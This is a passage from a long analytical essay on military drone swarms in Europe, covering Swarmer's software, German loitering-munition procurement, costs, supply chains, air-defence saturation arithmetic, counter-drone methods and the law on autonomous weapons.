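Broadcasting requires far fewer messages but only works if all the drones can receive each other's signals. When hills, distance or jamming prevent this, some drones must relay messages for others, which increases traffic. Swarmer's design splits a swarm of 690 into smaller groups. With 69 groups of ten, it would take 6,210 messages for each drone to send a separate message to every other drone in its group, though each drone would then have full information only about its own group. In April 2026 the company agreed to build in jam-resistant radios from HIMERA, a Ukrainian manufacturer, which suggests that the links still needed improvement.

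The RUSI commentary warns that high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another drone or a ground vehicle relays the signal. Newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more, and most drone engagements in Ukraine happen well within that distance, so range should become less of a problem. Jamming will be harder to overcome. Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets* claims that swarms given a target zone "can't be jammed", but an enemy can still jam the links between the drones. The drones also have no defence against gunfire. Swarmer's software keeps them apart on the way so that they do not form one large target.

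Forces News says that advanced chips and extra cameras make such drones expensive, while RUSI's Tollast thinks prices have fallen far enough for armies to use them up like ammunition. The added cost per mission depends on how many missions the drone survives. An extra $300 of equipment adds $15 per mission to a bomber that survives 20 missions, but the full $300 to an FPV drone that strikes once. This may be one reason Swarmer started with large drones and only later turned to groups of ten or more FPVs, its focus for the six or seven months before May 2026. Its first combat version worked with only one type of drone, according to Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*.

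The targets probably matter as much as any of these factors. Two bombers can drop up to 50 small bombs on a trench, and a third bomber would often add little. In a larger kind of attack that Hambling described to Forces News, scouts find several targets, a commander approves them, and each attack drone takes a different one. A scout then checks the damage, and follow-up drones attack whatever is left. The useful size of such a group depends on how many targets are within reach at once. That number is likely to be small along much of the front, because both armies disperse and hide their vehicles from drones.

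### Whether NATO must follow quickly

Fink and Westlake argue in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that NATO cannot treat such systems as technology for a distant future. Without coordinated autonomy, they write, people must manage each drone separately, decisions take longer, and units cannot reach the speed and scale that modern war requires. The allies have advanced drones and targeting software but have not consistently built coordination into their doctrine, purchasing and training.

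Their most original proposal is that NATO should define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before an autonomous mission can rely on it. A drone can navigate perfectly and still strike the wrong target because of a bad report, and once communications break down there may be no chance to correct it. Ukrainian forces already have practical thresholds of this kind, but many apply only to one unit or system.

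The Fink who co-wrote this article is Swarmer's co-founder, and both authors acknowledge that they develop such systems. Their example of good practice is Swarmer's partnership with Molfar Intelligence (2026), a Ukrainian company that collects and checks open-source information. Their commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but their main combat evidence is the total of 100,000 missions, from which readers cannot tell how many drones flew together or what they achieved.

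Ukraine's experience also contradicts part of the argument for swarms. It expected to use two million FPV drones in 2025, according to MEXC, and nearly every FPV drone still has its own pilot. An army with enough pilots can evidently fight on an enormous scale without coordinated autonomy. The Ukrainian team that beat NATO units in the Swedish exercise flew one drone at a time.

Neither Swarmer nor the Ukrainian armed forces have published a comparison of swarms with ordinary drones, and the result could depend on what an army is short of. Suppose nine people can fly either three ordinary drones, each with a 60 percent chance of hitting, or three swarms of three drones, each drone with a 30 percent chance. The ordinary drones would average 1.8 hits and the swarms 2.7, which is half as many hits per drone but 50 percent more per person. Swarms would therefore suit an army with plenty of drones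 and few pilots, but not one with few drones.

That gives NATO a better reason to hurry than the one Fink and Westlake stress. Ukraine trained only 5,000 drone operators in 2025, according to RUSI, and Britain has several hundred in all. Kupriienko says a school leaver can learn Swarmer's system in half an hour. If learning it takes no more than a day, software that reduces the need for pilots could help NATO armies more than it has helped Ukraine, though they would first have to buy many more drones. Tollast also argues that the lack of swarms in Ukraine does not prove they have little value, and cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, planned without such software, are less efficient than smaller salvos.

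The case for haste would be stronger if Russia already had working swarms. Hambling told Forces News that there were Russian claims of working swarms but no solid evidence, though Russia was plausibly only slightly behind. Kupriienko, who has a product to sell, says Russia has more resources and can plan development more systematically.

The allies could write the information standard now, because it would also apply to a single drone that searches for its own target. The evidence for buying swarms in large numbers is much weaker. To improve it, an exercise could have ordinary FPV crews and crews using Swarmer's software or Pasika attack the same targets under the same jamming. Observers would need to count hits, losses, attacks on the wrong object and everyone involved, including those who carry the drones.

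## Money, orders and production

Ukraine could test groups of three drones because it was already making drones by the hundreds of thousands. Other European armies would have to buy theirs first. For swarms to become the mass weapon described in the Vesti headline, governments would have to order tens of thousands of drones, and factories would have to replace them as fast as soldiers use them up.

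### Investors and public funds

European defence technology companies raised nearly $9 billion in 2025, and American investors supplied more than a third of it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). Stenlund (2026), in *Europa satsar stort på drönare med nya miljardinvesteringar*, cites a much lower McKinsey figure of €2.6 billion in 2025, up from about €200 million in 2021. The two counts probably use different definitions of the industry or include different kinds of finance. In both, only part of the money went to drones, since the industry also includes companies such as the radar satellite operator ICEYE.

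Stenlund reported in July 2026 that Helsing had raised new capital at a valuation of $18 billion. Quantum Systems announced its $1.2 billion round the same month. A valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares, so it reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not money it has received. Germany's first batch of HX-2s is worth about $316 million, less than 2 percent of Helsing's valuation. Helsing also develops jets and underwater drones, but its investors must be counting on far larger orders than Germany has approved so far.

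Public budgets are much bigger, though they don't show how much goes to swarms. Germany reported defence spending of €124.7 billion for 2026, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*, and is paying for 50,000 drones for Ukraine. The EU lends money to governments through SAFE and supports research through the European Defence Fund. It has also proposed AGILE, a programme for rapid defence innovation, which the Bundestag (2026) listed for its defence committee in July. NATO's DIANA, which selected Scaleout, has set up 16 accelerators. The NATO Innovation Fund, financed by 24 governments, buys stakes in start-ups alongside private investors.

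### Germany's three strike drones

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first batches of Helsing's HX-2 and of the Virtus, a loitering munition from the Berlin start-up Stark. Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026) puts each contract at €268 million. In April, Rheinmetall signed a contract for its FV-014, with a first order of about €300 million. According to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, the defence ministry wanted three suppliers in case one never reached series production and so that commanders would have drones with different abilities.

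The Virtus takes off vertically, has a range of more than 130 kilometres and can stay up for 90 minutes, according to STARK (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that in tests at a British army base in Kenya in 2025, it missed its target both times, and one drone caught fire on impact after a battery fault. Days earlier it had failed twice in front of German evaluators. By the end of August 2026 it had passed trials with live warheads, so Stark seems to have fixed at least the worst faults. On 4 December, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported that a regiment in Varde was the first Danish unit to finish training on it.

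The options are worth several times as much as the first batches, but the published ceilings differ. IMI (2026), a German group that opposes militarisation, cites Financial Times figures of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. The budget committee then capped purchases at €1 billion per company and required the ministry to come back before buying more. In September, Stark still cited a €2.9 billion framework, according to Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026). The contract may well allow that much, but parliament has not agreed to spend it.

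The schedule has also slipped. In spring 2025, German media expected the larger contracts by the end of that year, according to Shephard Media's *Germany confirms loitering munitions contracts for its armed forces*, but the committee did not vote until February. The committee allowed series purchases only once a drone has passed qualification, the formal proof that a weapon meets its requirements. Großwald reported on 19 November that neither start-up's drone had passed, and that Rheinmetall's would follow later because Germany bought it later. The brigade in Lithuania is to be fully operational by the end of 2027, which leaves little time to correct a serious fault.

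These conditions protect taxpayers, since Germany can withdraw from a contract if the drone fails. They also make it risky for a company to expand its factory in advance, because most of the approved money is not yet committed to firm orders.

### What 10,000 drones would cost

Marcel Yon's imagined swarm of 10,000 drones can serve as a test of these prices. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the size of the first two batches, and DefenseMirror gives the size of Rheinmetall's. The comparison uses France's planned budget of €8.4 billion for 2024 to 2030, an average of €1.2 billion a year, because Germany's total defence spending does not show how much goes to drones.

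| | HX-2 | Virtus | FV-014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 4,300 for about €270 million | 2,200 for about €270 million | About 2,500 for about €300 million |
| Price per drone | €63,000 | €123,000 | €120,000 |
| Price of 10,000 | €630 million | €1.23 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Share of one year's French drone budget | 52% | 102% | 100% |
| Price per hit, if a quarter of the drones hit | €251,000 | €491,000 | €480,000 |

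Buying 10,000 drones would cost Germany between 0.5 and 1 percent of a year's defence spending. The same number would cost France half or all of a year's drone budget, which also has to cover its large reconnaissance and combat aircraft.

The last row uses a hit rate from hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), which reports that the German forces apparently expect at least 25 percent of these drones to hit in combat. At that rate, 10,000 drones would make about 2,500 hits. Half a million euros per hit is good value against a Russian T-90M tank, which costs about €4.5 million, but poor value against a lorry.

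The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The quantities are right.** AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) reported an "unspecified number" of drones.
- **The whole price belongs to the drones.** In fact the February contracts also cover training equipment, peripheral systems and documentation, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). Rheinmetall's price includes ground stations, as the left-wing newspaper junge Welt reported. This makes the drones look dearer than they are. At the €17,500 that The New York Times reported for one HX-2, 10,000 would cost €175 million.
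- **The price stays the same for larger orders.** It would probably fall, unless the companies ran short of parts.

The totals exclude much of what a swarm needs, including scouts to find targets, additional launchers, jam-resistant radios, swarm software and storage. They also exclude replacements and crews. If training, ageing batteries and new kinds of jamming forced an army to replace a fifth of its 10,000 HX-2s each year, it would spend another €126 million a year. Launching all 10,000 at once would take 10,000 pilots with one drone each, or 556 operators with 18 each.

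The price per drone is also a poor guide to which one is the better buy. The manufacturers attribute the price differences to technology, according to Table.Media's *Loitering munition* (2026). The Virtus, for example, can fly back to its operator if it finds no target, so buyers may be paying more partly for the chance of a second attempt.

Factory output is a tighter limit than money. At 300 drones a month, Helsing would need 33 months to make 10,000. Stark promises "several thousand" within two years of qualification. If that means 4,000, it would need five years to make 10,000. Ukraine made about 200,000 drones a month in early 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Bolstering defence and deterrence*. At that rate, it would take a day and a half to make 10,000, though most of Ukraine's drones were far simpler and cheaper than Helsing's HX-2.

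### Parts from China

Ukraine reached that output with Chinese parts. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that interviewed soldiers and developers there, estimates that about 70 percent of the parts in drones made in Ukraine come from China. EU manufacturers also rely on Chinese batteries, motors, magnets, electronic controllers and cameras. The Ukrainian company VYRIY has made 1,000 drones described as "all-Ukrainian", but its chief executive acknowledged that the company still imports some components, mainly from China.

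China has already restricted exports of drones and parts for military use, and the American manufacturer Skydio had to ration batteries. European parts are generally better but can cost up to ten times as much. If a €500 FPV drone contained €300 worth of Chinese parts, replacing them at ten times the price would add €2,700, and an army with a fixed budget could buy less than a sixth as many drones. The same increase would add only about 4 percent to the price of an HX-2. Leaving Chinese suppliers would therefore raise prices proportionally much more for the cheap drones on which the largest swarms would depend than for expensive ones.

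Rheinmetall (2026) advertises the FV-014 as developed and manufactured entirely in the EU. Production in the EU reduces the risk that a foreign government will stop assembly, but the company has not stated where the magnets, battery cells and chips come from. A buyer worried about a blockade would have to ask for the origin of each critical part and its components.

### Stockpiles or spare factories

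Drones can become obsolete long before they wear out. Ukraine used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 widely early in the war, but by 2023 Russian countermeasures had made it much less useful. According to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*, German defence minister Boris Pistorius cautioned that drones might not stay so dominant. His ministry has put an innovation clause in its contracts to keep the drones up to date. Such a clause works well for software, but fitting a new radio or motor means opening up every stored drone.

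The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build an industry that can quickly change its designs and raise output, rather than buy large numbers of particular foreign models. It recommends drones with interchangeable components, so that manufacturers can swap out a part that no longer works against the enemy. However, a war may start before the factories are ready.

A simple calculation shows how much stock an army would still need. Suppose it uses 3,000 drones a month from the first day, and the factory raises its output evenly from zero to 3,000 a month over half a year. Soldiers use 18,000 drones in that time and the factory delivers 9,000, so the army must have the other 9,000 in store. In general:

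stock needed = ½ × drones used per month × months until the factory keeps up

If the factory needed only three months, 4,500 drones would be enough, and the army would save about €283 million at the HX-2's batch price. It could spend less than that on idle machines, trained staff and stored parts and still save money, and fewer stored drones would go out of date. The army would still need a stockpile, since even a fast factory delivers little in the first weeks.

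Helsing's factory is small and movable, so assembly is probably easy to expand, and a wartime shortage would more likely be of parts. Germany might sensibly keep a moderate stock of finished drones and a larger store of motors, batteries and chips that fit several models, while placing small, regular orders to keep the workforce in practice.

### Larger European companies and their critics

There is also a dispute over who should own this industry. *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), a brief by Tevian Thomson published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that Europe needs "neo-primes", young AI companies big enough to supply targeting, intelligence and command software and to integrate weapons themselves. The best-known examples, Palantir and Anduril, are American. The brief cites the US restrictions that cut off foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced AI models in June 2026 as proof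 that a foreign government can take away technology a European army relies on.

Size could also help with production, because a company with large reserves can build a factory before the order arrives. But a big European company can still depend on others. Thomson accepts that neo-primes mostly make applications, which run on AI models, chips and data centres that they often do not control. American investors provide a large share of the capital, and Chinese companies supply many of the parts. The German Marshall Fund proposes distinguishing between kinds of sovereignty, such as political, industrial, data and operational, and deciding which need full protection. A government could then accept American shareholders in a drone company while insisting that it can change the software and keep the factory running without permission from abroad.

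Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) are far more critical of the industry's growth. Their book-length investigation for the Italian organisation info.nodes, *AI*, describes a market of "opaque actors" into which private capital and NATO funds are pouring while investors drop their old objections to weapons. They also criticise public universities' role in military research funded by the European Defence Fund. In 2021 the EU promised not to fund lethal weapons without meaningful human control. That promise is hard to enforce for swarms, because a company can develop navigation or coordination software with public money and later use it in such a weapon.

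The German purchases support some of this criticism. Green politicians objected to the American billionaire Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, and one complained that the government could not explain how much influence he had. Pistorius replied that Thiel's share was below 10 percent and gave him no insight into the company's operations, and the ministry accepted a written commitment from Stark. IMI notes that Stark hired a former deputy defence spokesman of the governing SPD's parliamentary group, and that the ethical criteria central to Germany's debate on armed drones in 2020 and 2021 were no longer being discussed. According to junge Welt, members of parliament still had neither prices nor quantities shortly before the vote on Rheinmetall's contract.

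None of this proves that investors steered the decision, and the budget committee cut the programme to less than half of what the ministry had wanted for the two start-ups. But investors counting on larger orders also have an interest in looser rules. Thomson's case for bigger suppliers would be stronger if public money came with a duty to disclose major shareholders, prices, test results and the origin of critical parts. Armies have good reason to keep stock levels and monthly output secret from an enemy, but they could give those numbers to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

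## Whether air defences could stop a large swarm

Vesti reported a warning from Jens Römer of the German agency Zitis that existing air defences would hardly cope with an attack by 10,000 autonomous drones. Zitis, which falls under the interior ministry, develops technical tools for police and domestic intelligence and does not operate air defences. Römer's view is therefore an informed opinion about technology, and Vesti gave no test or calculation to support it.

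Others expect trouble from far fewer drones. NATO shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania in September 2026. The Ukrainian expert Zvenyhorodskyj told Niemeyer (2026), in *Das Risiko ist enorm, dass die Nato-Flugabwehr überfordert wäre*, that if Russia sent 100, there would be an enormous risk of them overwhelming the alliance's air defences. Hoffmann (2026), in *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile Swarms*, calls it foolish to assume that Russia's greatly increased production of unmanned munitions threatens only Ukraine. These are also opinions, but simple arithmetic supports them.

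### How saturation works

Suppose 100 drones arrive together and the defence can try to stop only 60 of them, once each, before they reach their targets. If 80 percent of the attempts succeed, the defence stops 48 drones. The other 52 get through, 12 because the attempt failed and 40 because the defence made no attempt.

The limit of 60 may come from time as well as ammunition. A drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in three minutes. If the defence can open fire at that distance and each engagement takes a launcher 12 seconds, one launcher can make 15 attempts and four can make 60.

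Changing one assumption at a time shows what helps most:

| Situation | Drones attacking | Engagements | Success rate | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 80% | 52 |
| Perfect accuracy | 100 | 60 | 100% | 40 |
| Twice as many launchers | 100 | 120 | 80% | 4 |
| Twice as many drones | 200 | 60 | 80% | 152 |

Doubling the launchers works so well because the defence can fire at every drone once and still have 20 attempts left for the 20 it missed. Once an attack exceeds the defence's capacity, every additional drone gets through, and better accuracy cannot help because the defence has no time to engage those drones.

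If all 10,000 drones in the forecast attacked one place, even a defence with ten times the capacity in the example would stop only 480. An attacker would more likely spread them out. If the drones were divided equally among 100 sites, each with the defence in the first row, the defences could make 6,000 engagements in total, and about 5,200 drones would get through. Römer's warning is plausible in either case, provided an enemy can build, launch and direct that many drones.

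### What the raids on Ukraine have tested

No air defence has faced 10,000 drones at once. The nearest evidence comes from Russia's use of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that destroys itself on impact. UNITED24 Media's *Is Europe Ready for Russia's Shahed Swarms* reports that Russia launched 6,297 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025, 16 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of about 200 a day, Russia would have needed seven weeks to launch 10,000.

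*Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a campaign meant to wear down Ukraine's air defences through sheer numbers. Ukraine stopped most of the drones. According to the brief, launches peaked at about 1,100 a week and hits reached about 110 a week. If both figures describe the same period, roughly one drone in ten hit its target.

That is a far better result than in the worked example, partly because the conditions were easier. Shaheds fly for hours over defended territory, so several units can each try to stop the same drone, and a week's launches do not all arrive in the same three minutes. But the number of hits was nearly ten times the previous year's average. If a defence always stops 90 percent of drones, ten times as many drones will do ten times the damage.

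Russia has also concentrated its attacks. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* identifies 157 coordinated waves since September 2022 that combined drones with cruise and ballistic missiles. The average wave grew from about 100 weapons early in the war to nearly 300 by 2025. By the middle of that year the gap between waves had shrunk to eight days, and the shortest gap after that was two days. A defence that fired one interceptor at each of 300 weapons would have to replace about 38 interceptors a day to be ready for another wave after eight days, or 150 a day after two.

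Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises newspapers for often calling these attacks swarms. An ordinary Shahed follows a route set before launch and does not take over the target of another drone that has been shot down. Russian planners coordinate the waves by choosing routes and launch times. The raids therefore test how a defence copes with large numbers and good planning, but not how it copes with drones that change their plan together in flight.

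### What coordination would add

The same example can give an estimate of the advantage of coordination in flight. Suppose the 100 drones are to attack 50 targets and people have assigned two drones to each before launch. The defence stops 48 drones at random, and every drone that gets through hits its target. The chance that the defence stops both drones assigned to any one target is about 23 percent. On average, about 11 targets escape and 39 are hit, some of them twice.

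If the 52 surviving drones can communicate and reassign the targets, they can hit all 50. Coordination would then increase the number of targets hit by about 30 percent without adding a drone. The gain would be larger if the original plan was poor, and smaller if some drones lacked the battery to reach a new target.

Drones that communicate could also correct their timing. If headwinds delayed half of them by several minutes, an uncoordinated attack would arrive in two parts, giving the launchers time to shoot down more of the drones. A coordinated group could wait for the late drones and arrive together.

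Both advantages depend on links working while the defender is trying hardest to break them. The battlefield may also change faster than the software can follow. The Cipher Brief quotes Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, who thinks a swarm could attack a fixed site such as an airfield more easily than a moving force. He thinks the parts of swarm technology exist separately but that no one has yet combined them.

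Attackers can do great damage without in-flight coordination between drones. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 FPV drones in Operation Spider Web, which relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine had brought the drones close to the bases in lorries, which left the defenders little time to react. With less warning, defenders can engage fewer drones, so a smaller attack can overwhelm them.

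### The price of stopping a drone

AFP's *Europe's top military powers launch 'low-cost' air defence* (2026) gives the usual economic argument that expensive missiles are not a cost-effective way to shoot down drones. The cost of stopping one drone is the price of an interceptor divided by its success rate. At 80 percent, an interceptor can therefore cost no more than four-fifths of the drone's price if the defender is to spend no more than the attacker:

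| Attacking drone | Price | Highest interceptor price at which spending is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Most common drone type in Ukraine, 2024 | $500 | $400 |
| HX-2, reported unit cost | €17,500 | €14,000 |
| HX-2, Germany's first batch | €63,000 | About €50,000 |
| Virtus, Germany's first batch | €123,000 | About €98,000 |

The $500 figure is an average that Capaul gives in a Swiss military journal. A drone able to work in a swarm would cost more.

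At the other extreme, the most modern interceptor for the American Patriot system costs roughly $4 million, according to US Army budget documents. If 80 percent of the interceptors hit their targets, stopping one drone would cost an average of $5 million, the price of 10,000 of the $500 drones. Firing a single Patriot missile at each of the 6,297 drones launched in July 2025 would have cost about $25 billion. Armies keep such missiles mainly to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, and a defender who fires them at cheap drones may run out.

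Comparing the prices of the two weapons can also mislead, because it leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending €400,000 to stop a €17,500 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a €20 million radar. This reasoning works for a single attack but is harder to apply when thousands of drones keep coming. By then, the more serious problem is usually that the defender runs out of missiles, because factories cannot replace them as fast as the enemy builds drones.

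### Which defences autonomy weakens

Jensen and Atalan recommend cheaper defences in several layers, including high-energy lasers. The main methods work in different ways, and autonomy does not affect them equally:

| Method | How it stops a drone | Main limit against a large group | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Bullets or exploding shells | Short range and usually one drone at a time | Small |
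| Interceptor drones | A collision or a nearby explosion | One interceptor for each attempt | Small |
| Jamming | Blocks data links or satellite navigation | Power falls with distance | Large, because the drone needs fewer outside signals |
| Microwaves | Disrupt or damage electronics | Short range and a risk to other equipment nearby | Small, though shielding can protect a drone |
| Lasers | Heat one part until it fails | One drone at a time, and less effective in fog, rain or smoke | Small |

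Camera guidance such as Auterion's could weaken jamming more than any other defence, because it needs neither the video link nor satellite navigation. European Security & Defence's *Countering the Swarm* (2022) adds that if a jammer blocks the satellite receivers of some drones in a swarm, the others can supply reference points to help them work out their positions.

However, the defender can also detect the signals that drones use to cooperate. European Security & Defence calls the swarm's internal network a significant vulnerability. Listening for its transmissions can give the first warning of an attack, and jamming them can stop the drones from coordinating. Drones that keep radio silence avoid this but have to follow their last agreed plan. In the earlier example, the 52 surviving drones would hit about 39 targets instead of 50 if they could not communicate, so jamming would help even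 if it brought down no drones.

A defender cannot count on detecting every attack by its radio signals, though. In a paper for Austria's military academy, Tebbe describes drones that people can steer over several kilometres without any detectable radio emission. These drones probably trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable resists jamming, but it ties each drone to a ground station and would be awkward for a large group of drones that cross paths.

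If jamming doesn't work, more drones get through, even when a defence has other ways to stop them. Suppose a defence has three layers, each stops 60 percent of the drones that reach it, and none runs out of shots. Of 100 drones, 40 get past the first layer, 16 past the second and about six past the third. If one of those layers is jamming and it has no effect on the drones, 16 get through instead of about six.

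Lasers and microwaves could replace some of that protection, but they solve different problems. A laser uses electricity instead of missiles, so each shot is cheap. If its range is 3 kilometres, a drone flying towards it at 200 kilometres per hour will be in range for about 54 seconds. At five seconds per drone, including the time to aim at the next one, the laser can stop about ten before the rest arrive. A large swarm could therefore still overwhelm the defence unless the defender has many lasers.

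A microwave weapon can affect every drone inside its beam. If each pulse disabled five drones, 12 pulses would disable as many as 60 single-target shots that all hit. *The Coming Wave of High-Powered Microwaves* (Pak, 2026) presents such weapons as revolutionary for defence against drones. They seem the best defence against a dense swarm, but a swarm that spread out would have fewer drones in each beam. The defender must also avoid damaging friendly electronics in the same direction.

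That restriction is especially important near homes and airports. *Drone defence*, a project page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes broadband jamming, electromagnetic interference and shooting as often unsuitable in civilian areas because they can endanger bystanders. It proposes interceptor and capture drones instead. A capture drone can remove one intruder safely but may have to carry it away before returning for another, so it is poorly suited to stopping 100 at once.

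Ordinary interceptor drones are easier to use in large numbers. Quantum Systems and the Ukrainian manufacturer WIY Drones plan to supply 15,000 of them to Ukraine's National Guard, according to Table.Media's *Drone warfare*. If 80 percent hit their targets, they could stop 12,000 drones, or nearly two months of attacks at the July 2025 rate.

Defenders who use interceptor drones face the same shortage of pilots as attackers do. Swarm software could reduce the number of pilots they need, but a person who spent ten seconds approving each interception would have time to approve fewer than 20 of the 60 engagements in the worked example.

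Layered defence can also start before launch. Jensen and Atalan call for strikes on Russian drone factories and launch sites, and for cutting off the Chinese electronics that Russia uses. Striking launch sites is practical against Shaheds because many come from a few known places, such as Primorsko-Akhtarsk in southern Russia. It would be much harder against small drones in containers or lorries, which can be almost anywhere within range.

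### Europe's attempts to catch up

On 20 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland announced a joint programme called Low-Cost Effectors and Autonomous Platforms, or LEAP. An effector is anything that acts on a target, such as a missile or an interceptor drone. German defence minister Boris Pistorius said in Kraków that the five countries wanted to develop new systems quickly and cheaply, mainly against drones, and then produce them in large numbers.

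The British minister Luke Pollard said that each country had committed a "multi-million" sum and that production of the first components should start within 12 months. The target of February 2027 is therefore for parts, not a working defence. "Multi-million" covers a wide range of sums. For comparison, Germany alone is spending about €300 million on its first 2,500 or so Rheinmetall loitering munitions. Unless the contributions are similarly large, LEAP can pay for development and early production but not for the thousands of interceptors that its members would need.

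Investment in counter-drone systems rose sixfold in 2025, according to a confidential EU report leaked in October and described in Euronews' *Only a third of EU counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030* (2026). But only a third of the programmes are expected to deliver by 2030 because, according to the report, purchasing is fragmented and industry has difficulty keeping up with drone technology.

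Euronews also describes the proportion as one in three systems being "on track", which is slightly different from being ready by 2030, because a programme due in 2032 could also be on track. Nor does a count of programmes measure protection, since the successful third might include the largest purchases of interceptors or consist mostly of small projects for airports.

Still, the explanation is credible. Tebbe says that drones change quickly, while an army needs time to specify, develop and introduce a countermeasure, and that some important components have to come from China. Fragmented purchasing makes this worse if each country buys radars and launchers that cannot exchange data on the attack. Two neighbouring defences might then fire at the same drone and leave another untouched, a mistake that coordination helps attackers avoid.

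### The case for the attacker

The CSIS report *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) considers swarms from the attacker's side. Benjamin Jensen, who also co-wrote the brief on Shahed attacks, observes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. He concludes that drone swarms could restore the attacker's advantage, but only if commanders have a clear concept for using them.

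The report applies this argument to possible American operations in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, the Baltic states and the South China Sea. Drones with the HX-2's range of 100 kilometres could reach much of Kaliningrad from Poland or Lithuania. In the South China Sea, however, ships or aircraft would have to carry small drones much of the way, and the enemy could attack those ships or aircraft before they released any drones.

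All three cases are hypothetical, so they can show how a swarm might help but not how often it would succeed. The conclusion holds only if the swarm works under jamming, there are enough drones to form it and commanders are trained to use it. American officials acknowledged in the Swarm Forge solicitation that the United States lacked the inventory and the doctrine. The Pentagon therefore has yet to meet Jensen's condition of a clear concept.

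The result also depends heavily on the strength of the defence. In the worked example, raising the assumed number of engagements from 60 to 120 cut the drones that got through from 52 to four, turning a breakthrough into a failed attack. Outsiders do not know how many engagements Russian forces in Kaliningrad could manage, and the number would change as launchers ran out of ammunition or reinforcements arrived.

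Jensen had argued for swarms earlier in *Send In the Swarm*, calling them a cheap, low-risk way to help Ukraine and proposing to send them together with surface-to-air missiles. Drones threatening Russian artillery would force it to pull back or fire less, which would help the defence even if they destroyed few guns. This aim is more modest than breaking through a prepared front and requires fewer assumptions.

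The recommendations for defence and attack also conflict. Jensen and Atalan want Western governments to develop cheap ways of stopping large numbers of drones. If those methods work, Russia and China can develop them too, and an American swarm would have to succeed before they did so.

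## Human control and the law on autonomous weapons

An army that launches a swarm must obey the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, states in *Frequently asked questions* that this law covers all means of warfare, including those that use AI. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, agrees. The dispute is over what the existing rules require when software chooses the target, and whether those rules are enough.

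The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Such a weapon does not need AI, so a landmine qualifies. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has picked, does not qualify. By this definition, Auterion's Maryland swarm was not an autonomous weapon. Scaleout's drone at Karlskoga was one if it carried out the strike that the press reported.

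### What the existing rules require

Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only fighters and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. Tanks, radars and warships are military by nature, but other objects become targets only through their use. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it has gone back to carrying civilians. Software that recognises shapes is much better suited to targeting tanks than buses, because a tank's status rarely depends on who is inside.

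People are even harder to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some countries treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC warns that swarms attacking people without recognising surrender could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. If all the drones run the same software, they may all misclassify the same gesture.

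The ICRC also holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Countries disagree about when such an attack begins, but the ICRC's answer is practical because activation is the last moment when a person is certain to be involved.

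Suppose 18 drones each search a separate area, and a civilian vehicle enters each area every 30 minutes on average. In an hour, one drone would meet about two vehicles and the whole swarm about 36. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a target, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4 percent for two vehicles and 52 percent for 36. Eighteen separate missions would carry the same total risk, but 18 people could have examined one area each.

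The ICRC goes further where the drones in a swarm influence one another, because their joint behaviour may be predictable only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that such swarms, if they rely on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal everywhere. This seems too sweeping, since artillery shells also scatter unpredictably within a known spread, and armies may legally fire them where that spread is small enough. A swarm could meet a similar standard if tests established reliable limits on its behaviour, though no European company has published such limits. Establishing them is easier when the software does not change during flight.

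The rule of **proportionality** forbids a commander to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two, and the assessment can change during a swarm's attack. For example, six missile launchers may depend on one radar. Once a drone has destroyed the radar, destroying the launchers brings less military advantage for a time, and a strike on the one beside a block of flats may no longer be justified. Some countries assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, which makes that strike easier to justify. Under either approach, someone has to consider the risk to the block of flats, and the person who activated the swarm may not have known that a launcher stood next to it.

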